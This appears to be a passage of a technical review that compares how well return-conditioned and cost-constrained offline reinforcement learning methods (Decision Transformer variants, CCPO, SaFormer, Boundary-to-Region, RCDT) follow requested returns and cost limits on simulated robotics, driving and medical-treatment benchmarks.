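Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured how closely the achieved return matches the target return. For each dataset, they chose seven evenly spaced targets spanning the range from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns. They trained three copies of each network and ran each copy for 100 episodes per target. They report results on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, so an error of 10 is a tenth of the range.

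On the ant medium-replay data, Decision Transformer earned far more than requested at every target. Its return-to-go fell at a nearly constant rate and ended well below zero, so the network didn't slow down as it approached the target. Tanaka and colleagues then examined its attention scores, which sum to one and set how much each input contributes to the next action. In the first layer, most of the weight went to the states and very little to the requests.

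The redesigned network, RADT, processes the requests separately from the states and actions. One component attends only to the requests, so their combined attention weight can't shrink towards zero. Another uses the current request to rescale and shift the network's internal representation of each state and action. The table shows the average error of Decision Transformer, then of RADT.

| Simulated body | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Medium |
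|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 → 3.5 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 37.3 → 26.3 |
| Halfcheetah | 7.2 → 1.8 | 17.0 → 10.6 | 36.9 → 36.3 |
| Hopper | 12.2 → 4.4 | 12.9 → 4.8 | 16.3 → 6.5 |
| Walker2d | 8.1 → 4.0 | 17.2 → 11.0 | 23.6 → 10.8 |

A policy that ignored the target return and always scored in the middle of the range would have an average error of 28.6. Decision Transformer has an average error of 28.5 over the four medium datasets, and it does worse than that policy on ant and halfcheetah. Its average error on the medium-replay data is 12.7, which fits the close match that Chen and colleagues reported on that data for halfcheetah and walker2d.

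### Why RADT did not help on one dataset

RADT cut the error on the ant medium-replay data by 85% but made no measurable difference on the halfcheetah medium data. The likely explanation is how the data were recorded. Medium-replay data come from an agent at many stages of learning, so low and high returns correspond to different ways of moving. The medium data for each body come from a single policy, so differences in return arise largely from chance and give the reweighting formula almost no useful information, however the network treats the requested return.

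Tanaka and colleagues give a related explanation, attributing the poor results on the ant and halfcheetah medium data to an extremely uneven distribution of recorded returns. They also report that some older networks produced the same return whatever the target, and suggest that training had fitted these networks to the returns where the data were concentrated.

The medium-replay data gave smaller errors than the medium data because they contain more varied behaviour. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since for the bodies that Chen and colleagues tested, each medium-replay dataset has between 25,000 and 400,000 steps and each medium dataset has a million.

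Having a single policy collect the data doesn't fully explain the result either, since RADT more than halved the error on the hopper and walker2d medium data, which were also collected that way. The scale used to measure error may also contribute. If most runs have nearly the same return, the range from the bottom 5% to the top 5% can be narrow, and an error of 36% of that range may be a small difference in actual movement.

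### A wider range of requests

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran six networks at target returns from the benchmark's minimum to its maximum, regardless of what the training data contained, so some targets were well outside the common returns. They report root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

On the halfcheetah medium data, Decision Transformer had an error of 29.2. It usually scores 43 on this dataset, and a policy that always scored 43 would have an error of about 30 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The target return therefore made almost no difference to the score, as Yang and Zhang also observed from the curves.

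The paper's own method, Q-Align DT, had an error of 12.4 on the same data. It trains a second network to estimate an action's value, the future reward expected to follow it. During training, the program randomly raises or lowers the request and compares the actions that the main network proposes for the original and changed requests. It applies a penalty if the higher request leads to the action with the lower estimated value. The value estimates use information about individual actions that a run's total return does not show, which may be why this method succeeds on data where RADT did not.

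Q-Align DT's highest score on this dataset was 65. A policy that matched every requested score up to 65, and scored 65 on every higher request, would have an error of 12.0, close to the measured 12.4. Most of the remaining error may therefore come from requests for scores above 65 rather than from misses on lower ones.

The medium-expert data also allow a test of target returns that fall in a gap in the training data. They combine two policies of very different skill, so their returns should cluster around two levels with few runs between them. On halfcheetah, Q-Align DT's error across the whole range was only 1.2, too low for a large failure in the gap, while Decision Transformer's error was 19.8.

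In the retest, RADT beat Decision Transformer on eight of the nine datasets, but on the halfcheetah medium-replay data its error was 50.2, compared with 30.9 for Decision Transformer. Tanaka and colleagues had found errors of 1.8 for RADT and 7.2 for Decision Transformer on that dataset, with targets inside the range of the data. A policy that always scored 41, RADT's best reported score, would have an error of about 30, so RADT must have missed many targets by a wide margin. This would fit the trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues found, in which a network forced to use its target follows familiar targets closely but fails badly on unfamiliar ones. Differences in how the two teams trained RADT could also explain the reversal.

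Methods that pursue high scores follow low requests poorly. Yang and Zhang tested QT and QCS, two variants of Decision Transformer that also learn to prefer actions with high estimated value. Both earn much higher returns than the original, but their average errors were 34.2 and 32.8, compared with 21.4 for Decision Transformer. A developer who compared only the top scores would therefore choose a network with a less useful setting. On the walker2d medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7, close to the 69 that a policy would get by scoring QT's maximum of 113 at every request.

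Another reason low requests are difficult is that a body can earn a low return by walking slowly, stumbling or standing still, and these are hard to tell apart from a value estimate. When Yang and Zhang trained the value network without raised requests, Q-Align DT's errors grew mostly at low requests.

### Checking each action before using it

In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the highest-return runs from the hopper and walker2d medium-replay data to make some returns rare. They then requested returns in this thinned range and above the best remaining run. Decision Transformer's returns often strayed from the requested ones, while a network trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of the recordings usually stayed closer.

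Their method, Doctor, came closest. At each step, it samples many requests near the user's and generates an action for each. It then estimates each action's value and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the original request. If the request is above all the estimates, Doctor takes the action with the highest estimate, so the behaviour levels off instead of collapsing.

Pei and colleagues prove that the miss at a single step is at most

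ρ + 2ε

where ρ is the distance from the request to the true value of the nearest candidate, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates for the candidates. More candidates can reduce ρ but not ε. Both terms depend on the data, because the network proposes actions like those it has seen and the estimates are likely to be worst where examples are few. The bound also doesn't cover errors that accumulate over an episode.

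In a separate test on medium data, removing the check raised the average error from 16.2 to 26.2 on halfcheetah and from 12.0 to 28.6 on walker2d. On hopper, the error rose from 10.4 to 12.9, which was within the variation between runs.

*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why value estimates help beyond the data. Its test task has a single state, where an action a earns a reward of 1 − a². The data contain only actions with a size above 0.5, so every recorded reward is below 0.75. Decision Transformer had little ability to find the better actions near zero, and replacing the user's request with a predicted one didn't fix this. A value network fitted to the recorded rewards could guide the policy to those actions because the reward changes smoothly with the action. If the reward dropped suddenly in the unrecorded region,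 the same guidance could lead the policy into the drop.

The Atari results for target returns beyond the data may instead come from combining good parts of different runs, without any new actions, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

Some recent work on target returns doesn't measure whether the network follows them. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove the targets from the attention layers and use only the latest one to adjust the network's output directly. This raised Decision Transformer's scores by about 10%, whereas hiding the older targets had little effect. The design resembles one component of RADT, but a higher top score doesn't show that the network follows lower targets.

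### What a missed return means for safety

In the movement tasks, missing the target return means that a simulated body moves too slowly, too fast or badly. The halfcheetah reward, for instance, is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and includes no separate count of harmful events. A network that misses its target return by 30 points hasn't done what the user asked, but it hasn't necessarily hurt anyone. These studies are evidence about whether a numerical request controls behaviour, and about what happens when there is little data near the request.

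Failures can also matter more when the setting concerns caution. A network that does not respond to a request for an exceptionally high return still delivers its ordinary performance, which may be acceptable. But if the delivery robot does not respond to a request for 5 close passes, it makes its ordinary 50. The flat curve that Nguyen and colleagues regard as reliable would then be a safety failure, unless it levelled off at sufficiently careful driving.

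A low target return can make a system more cautious, but it can't replace a request for caution. On halfcheetah, Q-Align DT moved more slowly and cautiously at low targets. Yang and Zhang used this to set its speed on a related task it hadn't been trained on, by converting each target speed into a target return. It scored −142 on average, where zero would be ideal, while the other networks trained on the same data scored −755 or worse. This works because reward and speed are closely linked on halfcheetah. The delivery robot, however, could earn a low return by delivering few parcels and still pass close to many people.

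Pei and colleagues' experiment in EpiCare, a simulator of medical treatment, comes closest to measuring harm. The reward includes a bonus for remission, an equally large penalty for an adverse event, and smaller penalties for treatments and symptoms. The training data came from a simulated clinician that avoids risky treatments. Pei and colleagues requested target returns of 0.4 and then 0.8 times the best recorded return, and counted adverse events separately.

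Decision Transformer's results barely changed between the two requests, but Doctor's changed more. At the lower request, Doctor had 52% fewer adverse events and a 22% higher return than a policy that copied the data. At the higher request, it had 40% fewer adverse events and a 65% higher return than that policy. The higher request therefore increased Doctor's adverse events by about a quarter.

Both requested returns were below the best recorded return, so the trial doesn't test extrapolation. It shows that changing the target return can change the amount of harm, but the user can't specify that amount. Adverse events reduce the return in EpiCare, yet requesting a higher return produced more of them because the gains from aggressive treatment outweighed the penalties. A user who wanted to halve the number of adverse events would have to try different target returns to find one that did so.

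## Experiments with cost limits the agent was not trained on

Unlike a target return, a cost limit lets the user state directly how many harmful events are acceptable. The first substantial tests at limits not used in training date from 2023. CCPO learns by trial and error at a few limits and infers how to act at others, while Constrained Decision Transformer and SaFormer learn from recorded runs. In later retests, Constrained Decision Transformer was less reliable than its first results suggested.

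### How CCPO fills in the missing limits

CCPO, the method of Yao and colleagues, works in four steps.

1. Gather experience. Agents with limits of 20, 40 and 60 act in the simulator, and the program stores what happens.
2. Estimate values. For every action, the program estimates the future reward and the future cost at any given limit. Each estimate combines features of the situation and action with coefficients that depend only on the limit. Experience from all three limits improves the same features, so an estimate for a limit of 30 needs only new coefficients.
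3. Find the best feasible behaviour at many limits. For each one, the program reweights the current policy's actions by the formula below.
4. Fit one policy. A single network, which receives the state and the limit, learns to imitate the reweighted behaviour at all these limits. The program then repeats steps 3 and 4.

The formula in step 3 is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp[(reward value − λ × cost value) / η]

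λ is a price on cost, and η controls how strongly the values change the probabilities. The program solves for the λ and η that keep the expected cost within the limit and the new behaviour close to the old.

Suppose a fast action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 6, while a slow one has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. The old policy chose each half the time, and η is 1. If the weight on cost is zero, the new policy chooses the fast action 95% of the time, for an expected cost of 5.8. If the weight is 1, it chooses the fast action 12% of the time, for an expected cost of 1.6. A cost limit of 1.6 therefore requires a weight of about 1. With a limit of 10, the weight stays at zero because even the fast action's cost is below the limit.

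The final policy's training does include limits such as 30, but only through estimated values. No agent acted in the simulator under those limits.

### The test from 10 to 70

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five simulated tasks. In the Run tasks, a drone or a four-legged ant earns reward for running fast between two boundaries, and incurs a cost for crossing them or speeding. In the Circle tasks, a ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. They tested thirteen cost limits, from 10 to 70 in steps of 5, ten of which were not used in training.

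The experiments compared CCPO with two simpler approaches. One trains an ordinary agent at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and gives it the limit as an extra input. The other trains a separate policy for each of the three limits and combines the actions of the two nearest. For a limit of 30, it averages the actions of the policies for 20 and 40. For a limit of 10, it extrapolates from the same two policies, taking 1.5 times the action for 20 minus half the action for 40.

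The table shows the average constraint violation at the new limits. For the extra input, it shows only the version that did better on four of the five tasks. For the blend, it shows both versions, one with fixed-limit policies trained using TRPO and the other using PPO.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as an extra input | TRPO blend | PPO blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
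| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 | 11.07 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 | 0.21 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 | 11.18 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 | 6.73 |

Both blends had their largest violations on Drone-Run. A drone's movement doesn't change in proportion to its controls, so the average of two safe actions may be unsafe.

The TRPO blend was safer than CCPO on Ant-Run and earned only 8% less reward. The PPO blend was safer than CCPO on Drone-Circle but earned 45% less.

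The agent that received the limit as an input also did badly at the limits it was trained on. On Car-Circle, its average violation was 12.7 at the new limits and 12.2 over all limits, so it must have exceeded at least one of the three trained limits. It had trouble learning to use the setting at all. Three values may be too few for a network to learn to distinguish one limit from another.

Yao and colleagues increased the number of training limits for the TRPO blend from three to six, spaced evenly from 20 to 70. Its average violation over all tested limits fell from 48 to 30 on Drone-Run but rose from 7.8 to 11.9 on Car-Circle. CCPO, trained on three limits, had an average violation below 2 on both tasks.

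Most of CCPO's advantage seems to come from how it estimates values, with the situation and the limit handled separately. Without that separation, the violation at new limits rose from 0.47 to 7.74 on Drone-Circle and from 3.25 to 12.01 on Ant-Run. Without the step that finds the best feasible behaviour, the violation rose only to 2.73 and 3.96.

These averages combine six new limits that lie between trained ones with four (10, 15, 65 and 70) that lie outside the trained range. Limits of 65 and 70 are easy to obey, since an agent that behaves as if the limit were 60 satisfies both. Only 10 and 15 test whether the agent can be more careful than any of the agents whose experience it learned from, and the theoretical bound for CCPO doesn't cover limits below the trained range.

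The averages still put an upper bound on the violation at the strictest limit, 10. Violations are never negative, so the violation at any one of ten limits is at most ten times their average. On Drone-Run that bound is 3.3, so CCPO's cost at a limit of 10 was at most about 13. On Ant-Run the bound is 32, which is too loose to show much about CCPO's cost at that limit.

### Constrained Decision Transformer and impossible requests

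Constrained Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs labelled with the reward and cost still to come. Liu and colleagues found that adding a cost label to Decision Transformer was not enough to keep average costs within the limit. At a limit of 10, that simple version had average costs between 13 and 118 on five tasks like those above, while the full method had costs between 4.5 and 8.8.

One of their changes is to output a range of possible actions instead of a single one. The other deals with requests that no recorded run can satisfy, such as a high return at a very low cost. A network with no examples of such a request might pursue the return and exceed the limit, or do the reverse. Liu and colleagues therefore create examples in which safety takes priority:

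1. Draw a target cost at random from the recorded range, and a target return above the best one recorded at that cost.
2. Find the recorded run with the highest return among those that cost no more than the target.
3. Copy that run and raise its labels so that they start at the impossible request.

For a request of 48 parcels at a cost of 5, the program selects the round in the delivery robot's records with 14 parcels and a cost of 4. It copies that round and adds 34 to every return-to-go and 1 to every cost-to-go in the copy. The network learns to drive as the robot did on that careful round when given the impossible request.

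The copies also change the coverage, because their target costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 90. About 7% of the copies have a target below 10, compared with 0.2% of the original rounds. But all of those low-target copies come from the same two careful rounds, in which the agent may have been lucky.

Liu and colleagues tried two defences against lucky runs. One copies a variety of runs near the best one, and it kept the average cost within the limit even when 2% of the records were artificially lucky. The other deletes runs with unusual combinations of reward and cost. With this defence, the average cost exceeded the limit by 32% at the same level of contamination, and some normal runs were deleted as well. Deletion could also remove exceptionally careful runs, because they are unusual too. For the delivery robot, these could include the only two rounds that show how to meet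 a strict limit.

The copied runs worked as intended. When Liu and colleagues held the target cost fixed and kept raising the target return, the full method stayed within the cost limit, but a network trained without the copied runs eventually exceeded it.

They then held the target return fixed and varied the target cost. The actual cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest recorded cost, the actual cost levelled off. At those targets, a plain network trained to imitate the recorded actions, given the state and the target cost, did worse. Its cost rose steeply on one task, and its reward dropped on the others.

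This was a favourable test for two reasons. The new limits were looser than those used in training, so a policy that stopped adjusting would still be safe. The data also covered careful and careless runs more evenly than most real datasets would. The agent that produced the data trained under a limit that rose gradually, from 5 to 80 on most tasks, and Liu and colleagues then thinned the records so that no combination of reward and cost dominated.

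### A cost label is a target, not a ceiling

Liu and colleagues describe a request for a return of 80 and a cost of 10 as allowing a cost of at most 10. But the original labels record the cost that each run went on to incur, so the network learns to match the requested cost rather than just stay within it.

A policy that meets a cost limit of 20 on average will still exceed it in about half of its episodes if costs are spread evenly around 20, so users can't count on every episode staying within the limit.

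The two meanings also differ in how many training examples they provide for each limit. If the number is a target, only rounds with a cost near 85 are examples of how to respond to a request for 85, so very loose settings can be as rare as strict ones. If it is a ceiling, every round that cost less is a valid example too. All 1,000 of the delivery robot's rounds satisfy a limit of 90, but only one satisfies a limit of 5. Changing the labels to mean "at most" would therefore add far more training data for loose limits but almost none for strict ones.

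Liu and colleagues' copied runs partly treat the limit as a ceiling, because a round with a cost of 4 can carry a label of 5. CCPO always treats the limit as a ceiling. Once the limit is loose enough to allow the most rewarding behaviour, CCPO's penalty on cost is zero, and loosening the limit further has no effect.

### Retesting the Constrained Decision Transformer

In 2025, Wachi and colleagues plotted target cost against actual cost for trained versions of Constrained Decision Transformer. They set the target return to that of the best recorded runs. One curve lay above the diagonal, so the policy exceeded its limits. Another lay well below it, so the policy was needlessly cautious. A third crossed the diagonal, so the policy exceeded some limits and was needlessly cautious at others.

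Their results at two limits vary in the same way. In each task, they ran one trained policy with a limit of 20 and then 40. The costs below are calculated from the published ratios of cost to limit. Reward is scaled so that 1 is the highest return in the data. In the Velocity tasks, cost comes from speeding.

| Task | Cost at limit 20 | Cost at limit 40 | Reward at limit 20 | Reward at limit 40 |
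|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 18 | 44 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ant-Circle | 45 | 32 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Car-Circle | 20 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Drone-Run | 7 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Drone-Circle | 22 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Ant-Velocity | 7 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 2 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 1 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Car-Circle is close to ideal for a network that treats the cost limit as a target, and there the extra cost brought extra reward. On Ant-Run, Ant-Velocity and Hopper-Velocity, the looser limit raised the cost by between 20 and 26 without raising the reward. One would expect this if the network treats the limit as a target to reach.

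On Ant-Circle, tightening the limit from 40 to 20 raised the cost by about 40% and lowered the reward. This is probably not due to chance, since the five runs had almost identical results. A more likely cause is that the agent was also asked for the highest return in the data, which conflicts more strongly with a limit of 20 than with one of 40. The copied runs are supposed to resolve such conflicts, but they evidently didn't on this task.

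A low cost at a loose limit isn't always a fault. On HalfCheetah-Velocity, the policy used almost none of its budget, but its reward was already close to the best in the data.

A request that sets several limits at once can be unfamiliar in many more ways. Five possible values for each of three limits make 125 combinations, and the records may contain few of them. *CORMA* tested a version of Constrained Decision Transformer that takes several cost labels, using combinations of limits absent from training. The model still earned high rewards but did not reliably stay within all the limits at once.

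### SaFormer and the strictest limits

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a check on each action. Its network takes both the original limit and the cost-to-go and generates 128 target returns, each with an action. A second network estimates the future cost of each action, and the program rejects those whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget. From the rest, it chooses the action with the highest target return. The user doesn't have to supply a target return, and the check treats the limit as a maximum.

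The tests used the D4RL recordings of halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper. The researchers defined cost as total joint torque, a measure of wear on the motors. For each dataset, they set limits at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the recorded costs, so a tenth of the runs fell below even the strictest limit.

On halfcheetah, SaFormer met 11 of 12 limits. It exceeded the strictest limit on the medium-replay data, with a cost of 4,203 against a limit of 3,928. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this dataset was too small. It had 202 runs, while the other two had more than 1,000 each.

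The 11 successes were easier to achieve than they sound. On the medium data, the four limits ranged only from 4,490 to 4,526, so a policy that ignored the setting and always had a cost of 4,487 would have met them all. The medium-expert limits were nearly as close together. The failure occurred on the medium-replay data, the only data that required a substantial change in behaviour.

Across all three bodies, SaFormer met 26 of the 36 limits: four of nine at the 10th percentile, seven at the 20th, six at the 30th and all nine at the 50th. Dataset size can't fully explain the misses, because SaFormer also missed three of the four limits on the walker2d medium data, which is not small. With a limit of 1,877, its cost was 3,039.

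The check was responsible for most of the successes. Over the three looser percentiles, SaFormer met 22 of 27 limits with the check and 5 without it. On the halfcheetah medium-expert data, the network without the check had costs of 4,305, 4,308 and 4,306 at three different limits, so the two inputs describing the limit had almost no effect on its costs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested stricter limits than any in the training data, after removing the halfcheetah medium-replay runs with costs below 3,928.

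| Limit | Cost after training on records | Cost after new trials |
|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | 4,164 | 3,837 |
| 3,850 | 4,163 | 3,785 |
| 3,800 | 4,139 | 3,722 |
| 3,750 | 4,088 | 3,691 |
| 3,700 | 4,046 | 3,656 |

Before the new trials, SaFormer exceeded every limit. Tightening the limit by 200 lowered its cost by only 118.

To fix this, the program ran SaFormer with progressively lower cost limits, labelled each new run with the cost it incurred, and added it to the data. With 200 new runs, SaFormer met all five limits. The missing behaviour was therefore possible, but the original data had too few examples of it. The fix roughly doubled the size of the dataset, and early runs exceed the user's limit, which is acceptable for motor wear but not when driving past a school.

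### Why strict limits fail more often

In newer tests, strict limits were again the hardest to meet. *GAS* (2026) found that, on more complex tasks, Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded tight limits and became overly conservative as the limits loosened. Wachi and colleagues' results are more mixed. The agent met the limit of 20 on Ant-Run but not the limit of 40.

Scarce data is only one possible reason for worse results at strict limits. Even an agent that ignores the setting can pass at a loose limit, and the same error is a larger share of a strict limit. An error of 5 is half of a limit of 10 but only 7% of a limit of 70.

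A cost limit may also be too strict for an agent to do the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trained agents on six tasks, each with a limit of 20. Several agents still ran well in a simulated halfcheetah or humanoid body, but on two tasks, pushing an object and pressing buttons, every method's reward fell to nearly zero. The agents had trained with that limit, so the low rewards can't be the result of an unfamiliar limit.

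A fair test of a rare cost limit must compare the adjustable agent with one trained only for that limit. If only the adjustable agent fails, the problem is how it learned the setting. If both fail, the limit may be impossible to meet. SaFormer's new trials provide similar evidence on the halfcheetah task, but its failures on walker2d have no such comparison.

### What a simulated cost says about harm

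Simulated costs are useful for testing control because the user's requested limit and the agent's behaviour are measured in the same unit, and the simulator counts every event. These experiments can show whether a limit set at run time changes the amount of forbidden behaviour, and by how much. They do not measure how much harm that behaviour would do.

In Liu and colleagues' Run tasks, each step adds 1 to the cost if the robot is outside the boundaries and another 1 if it is speeding. The speeding penalty is the same however far the robot exceeds the speed limit, so a policy could halve its cost by eliminating only the mildest half of its violations. An Ant-Run episode has 200 steps, so a cost limit of 20 allows speeding for a tenth of the run.

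In hopper and walker2d, an agent can keep SaFormer's torque cost low by falling early, because the episode ends when the body falls. At the strictest limit on the walker2d medium-replay data, SaFormer's reward was 33, compared with 2,195 for Decision Transformer without a limit. SaFormer still exceeded the limit, and its low torque probably came from short episodes rather than gentle walking.

For severe harms, such as serious accidents, the appropriate cost limit may be zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any positive limit permits some violations and relies on an arbitrary judgement about acceptable risk. CCPO's tests went no lower than 10, and Liu and colleagues report that their method still has difficulty achieving zero violations. Success at limits of 20 or 40 is weak evidence of success at zero, where a policy has no room for small errors.

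Constrained Decision Transformer also needs a report of each cost as soon as it occurs, so that it can subtract the cost from the budget. A simulator reports every event, but a real delivery robot must detect close passes with its own sensors. If the sensors miss half of the close passes, a robot that has counted 5 has made 10.

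## Ways to make a cost limit hold, and how they did in trials

Constrained Decision Transformer, the method of Liu and colleagues, learns to match a requested cost rather than stay below it, and it has little to learn from when low-cost runs are rare. Later methods try to fix these problems by relabelling the recorded runs before training, penalising cost during training, checking each action while the system runs, or adjusting the requested cost given to the network without changing the network itself.

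Most of the trials use DSRL, a public collection of recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks. These include the Run, Circle and Velocity tasks, tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, push an object or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and nine driving tasks with varying traffic. Bai and colleagues describe the standard protocol, which tests every task at three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 for tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator, and 10, 20 and 40 for the rest. Researchers divide each cost by its limit, average the three ratios, and count the task as safe if the average is at most 1.

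Averaging across limits can hide a violation. If a task's ratios of cost to limit are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, they average 0.97, so the task counts as safe even though its cost exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

### Relabelling the recorded runs

Boundary-to-Region, a three-step method from Su, Peng and colleagues (*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), changes the data so that the cost label becomes an upper limit.

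1. Choose a limit and delete every recorded run that cost more.
2. In each remaining run, raise all the cost-to-go labels by the unused part of the limit.
3. Train a network to imitate the remaining runs, using the new labels.

With κ as the limit and C as the total cost of the run, step 2 is

new cost-to-go = old cost-to-go + (κ − C)

The delivery robot's round with 19 parcels had a cost of 8, so its original labels started at 8, fell to 5 after three close passes and ended at 0. With a limit of 20, the shift adds 12 to each label, so they start at 20, fall to 17 and end at 12. Every other round with a cost of 20 or less also starts at 20 after its own shift, so the network can learn how to act with a budget of 20 from all these rounds, rather than only from those with a cost of about 20.

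Boundary-to-Region was safe on 35 of the 38 tasks, compared with 21 for Constrained Decision Transformer in the same tests. It failed on two versions of Car-Circle and on Ant-Circle, with average ratios between 1.36 and 2.14. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to data in which high rewards nearly always came with high costs. On nine tasks, they also tested the method without the shift, and costs rose on nearly all of them, often above the limit.

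On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Boundary-to-Region earned an average reward of 0.42, against 0.54 for Constrained Decision Transformer, which often broke its cost limits. On the driving tasks, Boundary-to-Region was safer and also earned much more reward, 0.72 against 0.42.

However, these results provide little evidence about adjustable settings, because the main version of the method works for only one limit. Every training run starts with the same label, so the network can't learn what a different starting label means. A new limit requires a new round of deletion, relabelling and training, which takes about two hours per task on one graphics card.

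Su and colleagues also tried an adjustable version. They prepared separate copies of the data for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merged them, and trained one network on the result. The table shows the network's costs, calculated from the published ratios.

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy driving, sparse traffic | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Ball-Circle | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
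| Ant-Velocity | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

The costs rise with the limit on all three tasks, and only one of the nine costs exceeds its limit. That happened on a driving task, where a network trained only for a limit of 20 also exceeded that limit, by 8%. The task still counts as safe because the ratios of cost to limit were low at the other two limits. Each of the three limits had its own training copies, so the experiment doesn't test limits without them, such as 15 or 5.

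*CORMA* addresses tasks with several constraints. This version would take more resources on such tasks because each combination of limits would need its own filtered copy of the data, and the copies for the strictest combinations might be empty.

In another experiment directly relevant to rare settings, Su and colleagues set the limit to 10 and trained Boundary-to-Region on random samples of the runs that satisfied it. The costs were as follows.

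| Share of safe runs kept | Ball-Circle | Drone-Circle | Easy driving, sparse traffic | Medium driving, average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 25.7 |
| 5% | 25.0 | 23.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Every run in these samples obeyed the limit, but in three cases the trained policy's cost was more than twice the limit. With few examples, small errors probably take the robot into situations that none of the remaining runs contain. Su and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, but on Ball-Circle the cost barely changed between 50% and 20% and then nearly tripled, so an engineer who tested at 20% would have had no warning of the increase.

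With all the safe data, the method did well at strict limits. In a separate test on six tasks with limits of 5 or 10, its average cost stayed within the limit on every task, though only narrowly on Ball-Circle and Ant-Velocity, where the ratios of cost to limit were 0.98 and 0.99.

Su and colleagues also state a theorem that the limit holds with high probability if the network predicts costs accurately enough. But their proof only bounds the cost by the limit plus half of a planned safety margin, so the cost could still exceed the limit.

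### Penalising cost during training

Deleting high-cost runs also deletes useful examples of how to earn reward. RCDT (Bai and colleagues, February 2026) keeps all the runs and changes Constrained Decision Transformer's training objective in three ways.

The first gives each run a weight of

W = exp(α × R) / [1 + exp(γ × (C − c))]

R is the run's return, C is its cost, and c is a reference cost. The numbers α and γ control how strongly return and cost affect the weight. If c is 20, α is 0.05 and γ is 0.1, the cost part of the formula alone would give the delivery robot's careful round, with a cost of 4, about 18 times the weight of an ordinary round with a cost of 50. But the careful round delivered 14 parcels and the ordinary one delivered 40, so the return part reduces the ratio to about 5. With 900 ordinary rounds and two careful ones, the ordinary rounds still have most of the total weight.

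RCDT also trains two networks to estimate the future reward and future cost of an action. The training objective then favours actions with high estimated reward and penalises those with high estimated cost. The strength of the penalty, λ, adjusts itself by the rule

new λ = old λ + β × (estimated cost − κ)

with a minimum of zero. β is a step size. When the policy's estimated cost is above κ, the penalty grows, and when it is below, the penalty shrinks.

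In this rule, κ is a reference level the engineer fixes for each dataset before training, not the limit the user later requests. The penalty therefore discourages high-cost actions at every setting, but the network still depends on the cost-to-go labels to learn how to behave differently at 10 and at 40.

Bai and colleagues motivate these changes by extending the 2022 bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to pairs of return and cost. In the extended bound, coverage is the share of runs with exactly the requested return and cost, which is usually tiny when the requested return is high and the requested cost is low. As stated, the cost part of their theorem limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the request. Users need a limit on how far it can exceed the request, which probably follows from a similar argument.

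Tests of RCDT covered 34 of the DSRL tasks, leaving out the four with buttons, and used one trained policy per dataset for all three limits. RCDT was safe on 29 tasks, against 23 for Constrained Decision Transformer, and earned more reward on average in all three simulators. Unlike the main Boundary-to-Region results, these come from policies with an adjustable limit.

It is hard to tell from the published averages whether the strictest limit held, though. RCDT's average ratio on one pushing task was 0.99, but the cost at the strictest setting could have been almost three times the limit if the costs at the other two settings were near zero. On Drone-Run, the average ratio was 0.00, so the cost must have been below 1 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. That is safe, but the setting had almost no effect on the cost.

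Guo and colleagues proposed another approach in 2025, the constraint-conditioned actor-critic. An actor-critic trains a policy together with a network that estimates the value of the policy's actions. According to Wachi and colleagues, the constraint-conditioned version models how the states and actions in the data relate to cost limits, and uses this to restrain both the value estimates and the policy.

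Wachi and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks, using its developers' published code. It met a limit of 20 on four tasks and a limit of 40 on five. On Drone-Run, its cost was 152 when the limit was 20 and 69 when the limit was 40. It met both limits on Ant-Run but earned a reward of only 0.02, while other methods earned 0.7 or more, so the ant was barely doing its task. Wachi and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and the tested method's own developers might have tuned it better.

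Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a penalty in training with a check at run time. The network minimises

imitation error − α₁ × estimated reward + α₂ × estimated cost

where α₁ and α₂ set the importance of the two estimates. For impossible requests, the method uses the same kind of copied runs as Constrained Decision Transformer. At run time, the program uses the same estimates to discard actions that would exceed the limit, then takes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest. Hu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across the 38 DSRL tasks and successful adaptation to different limits.

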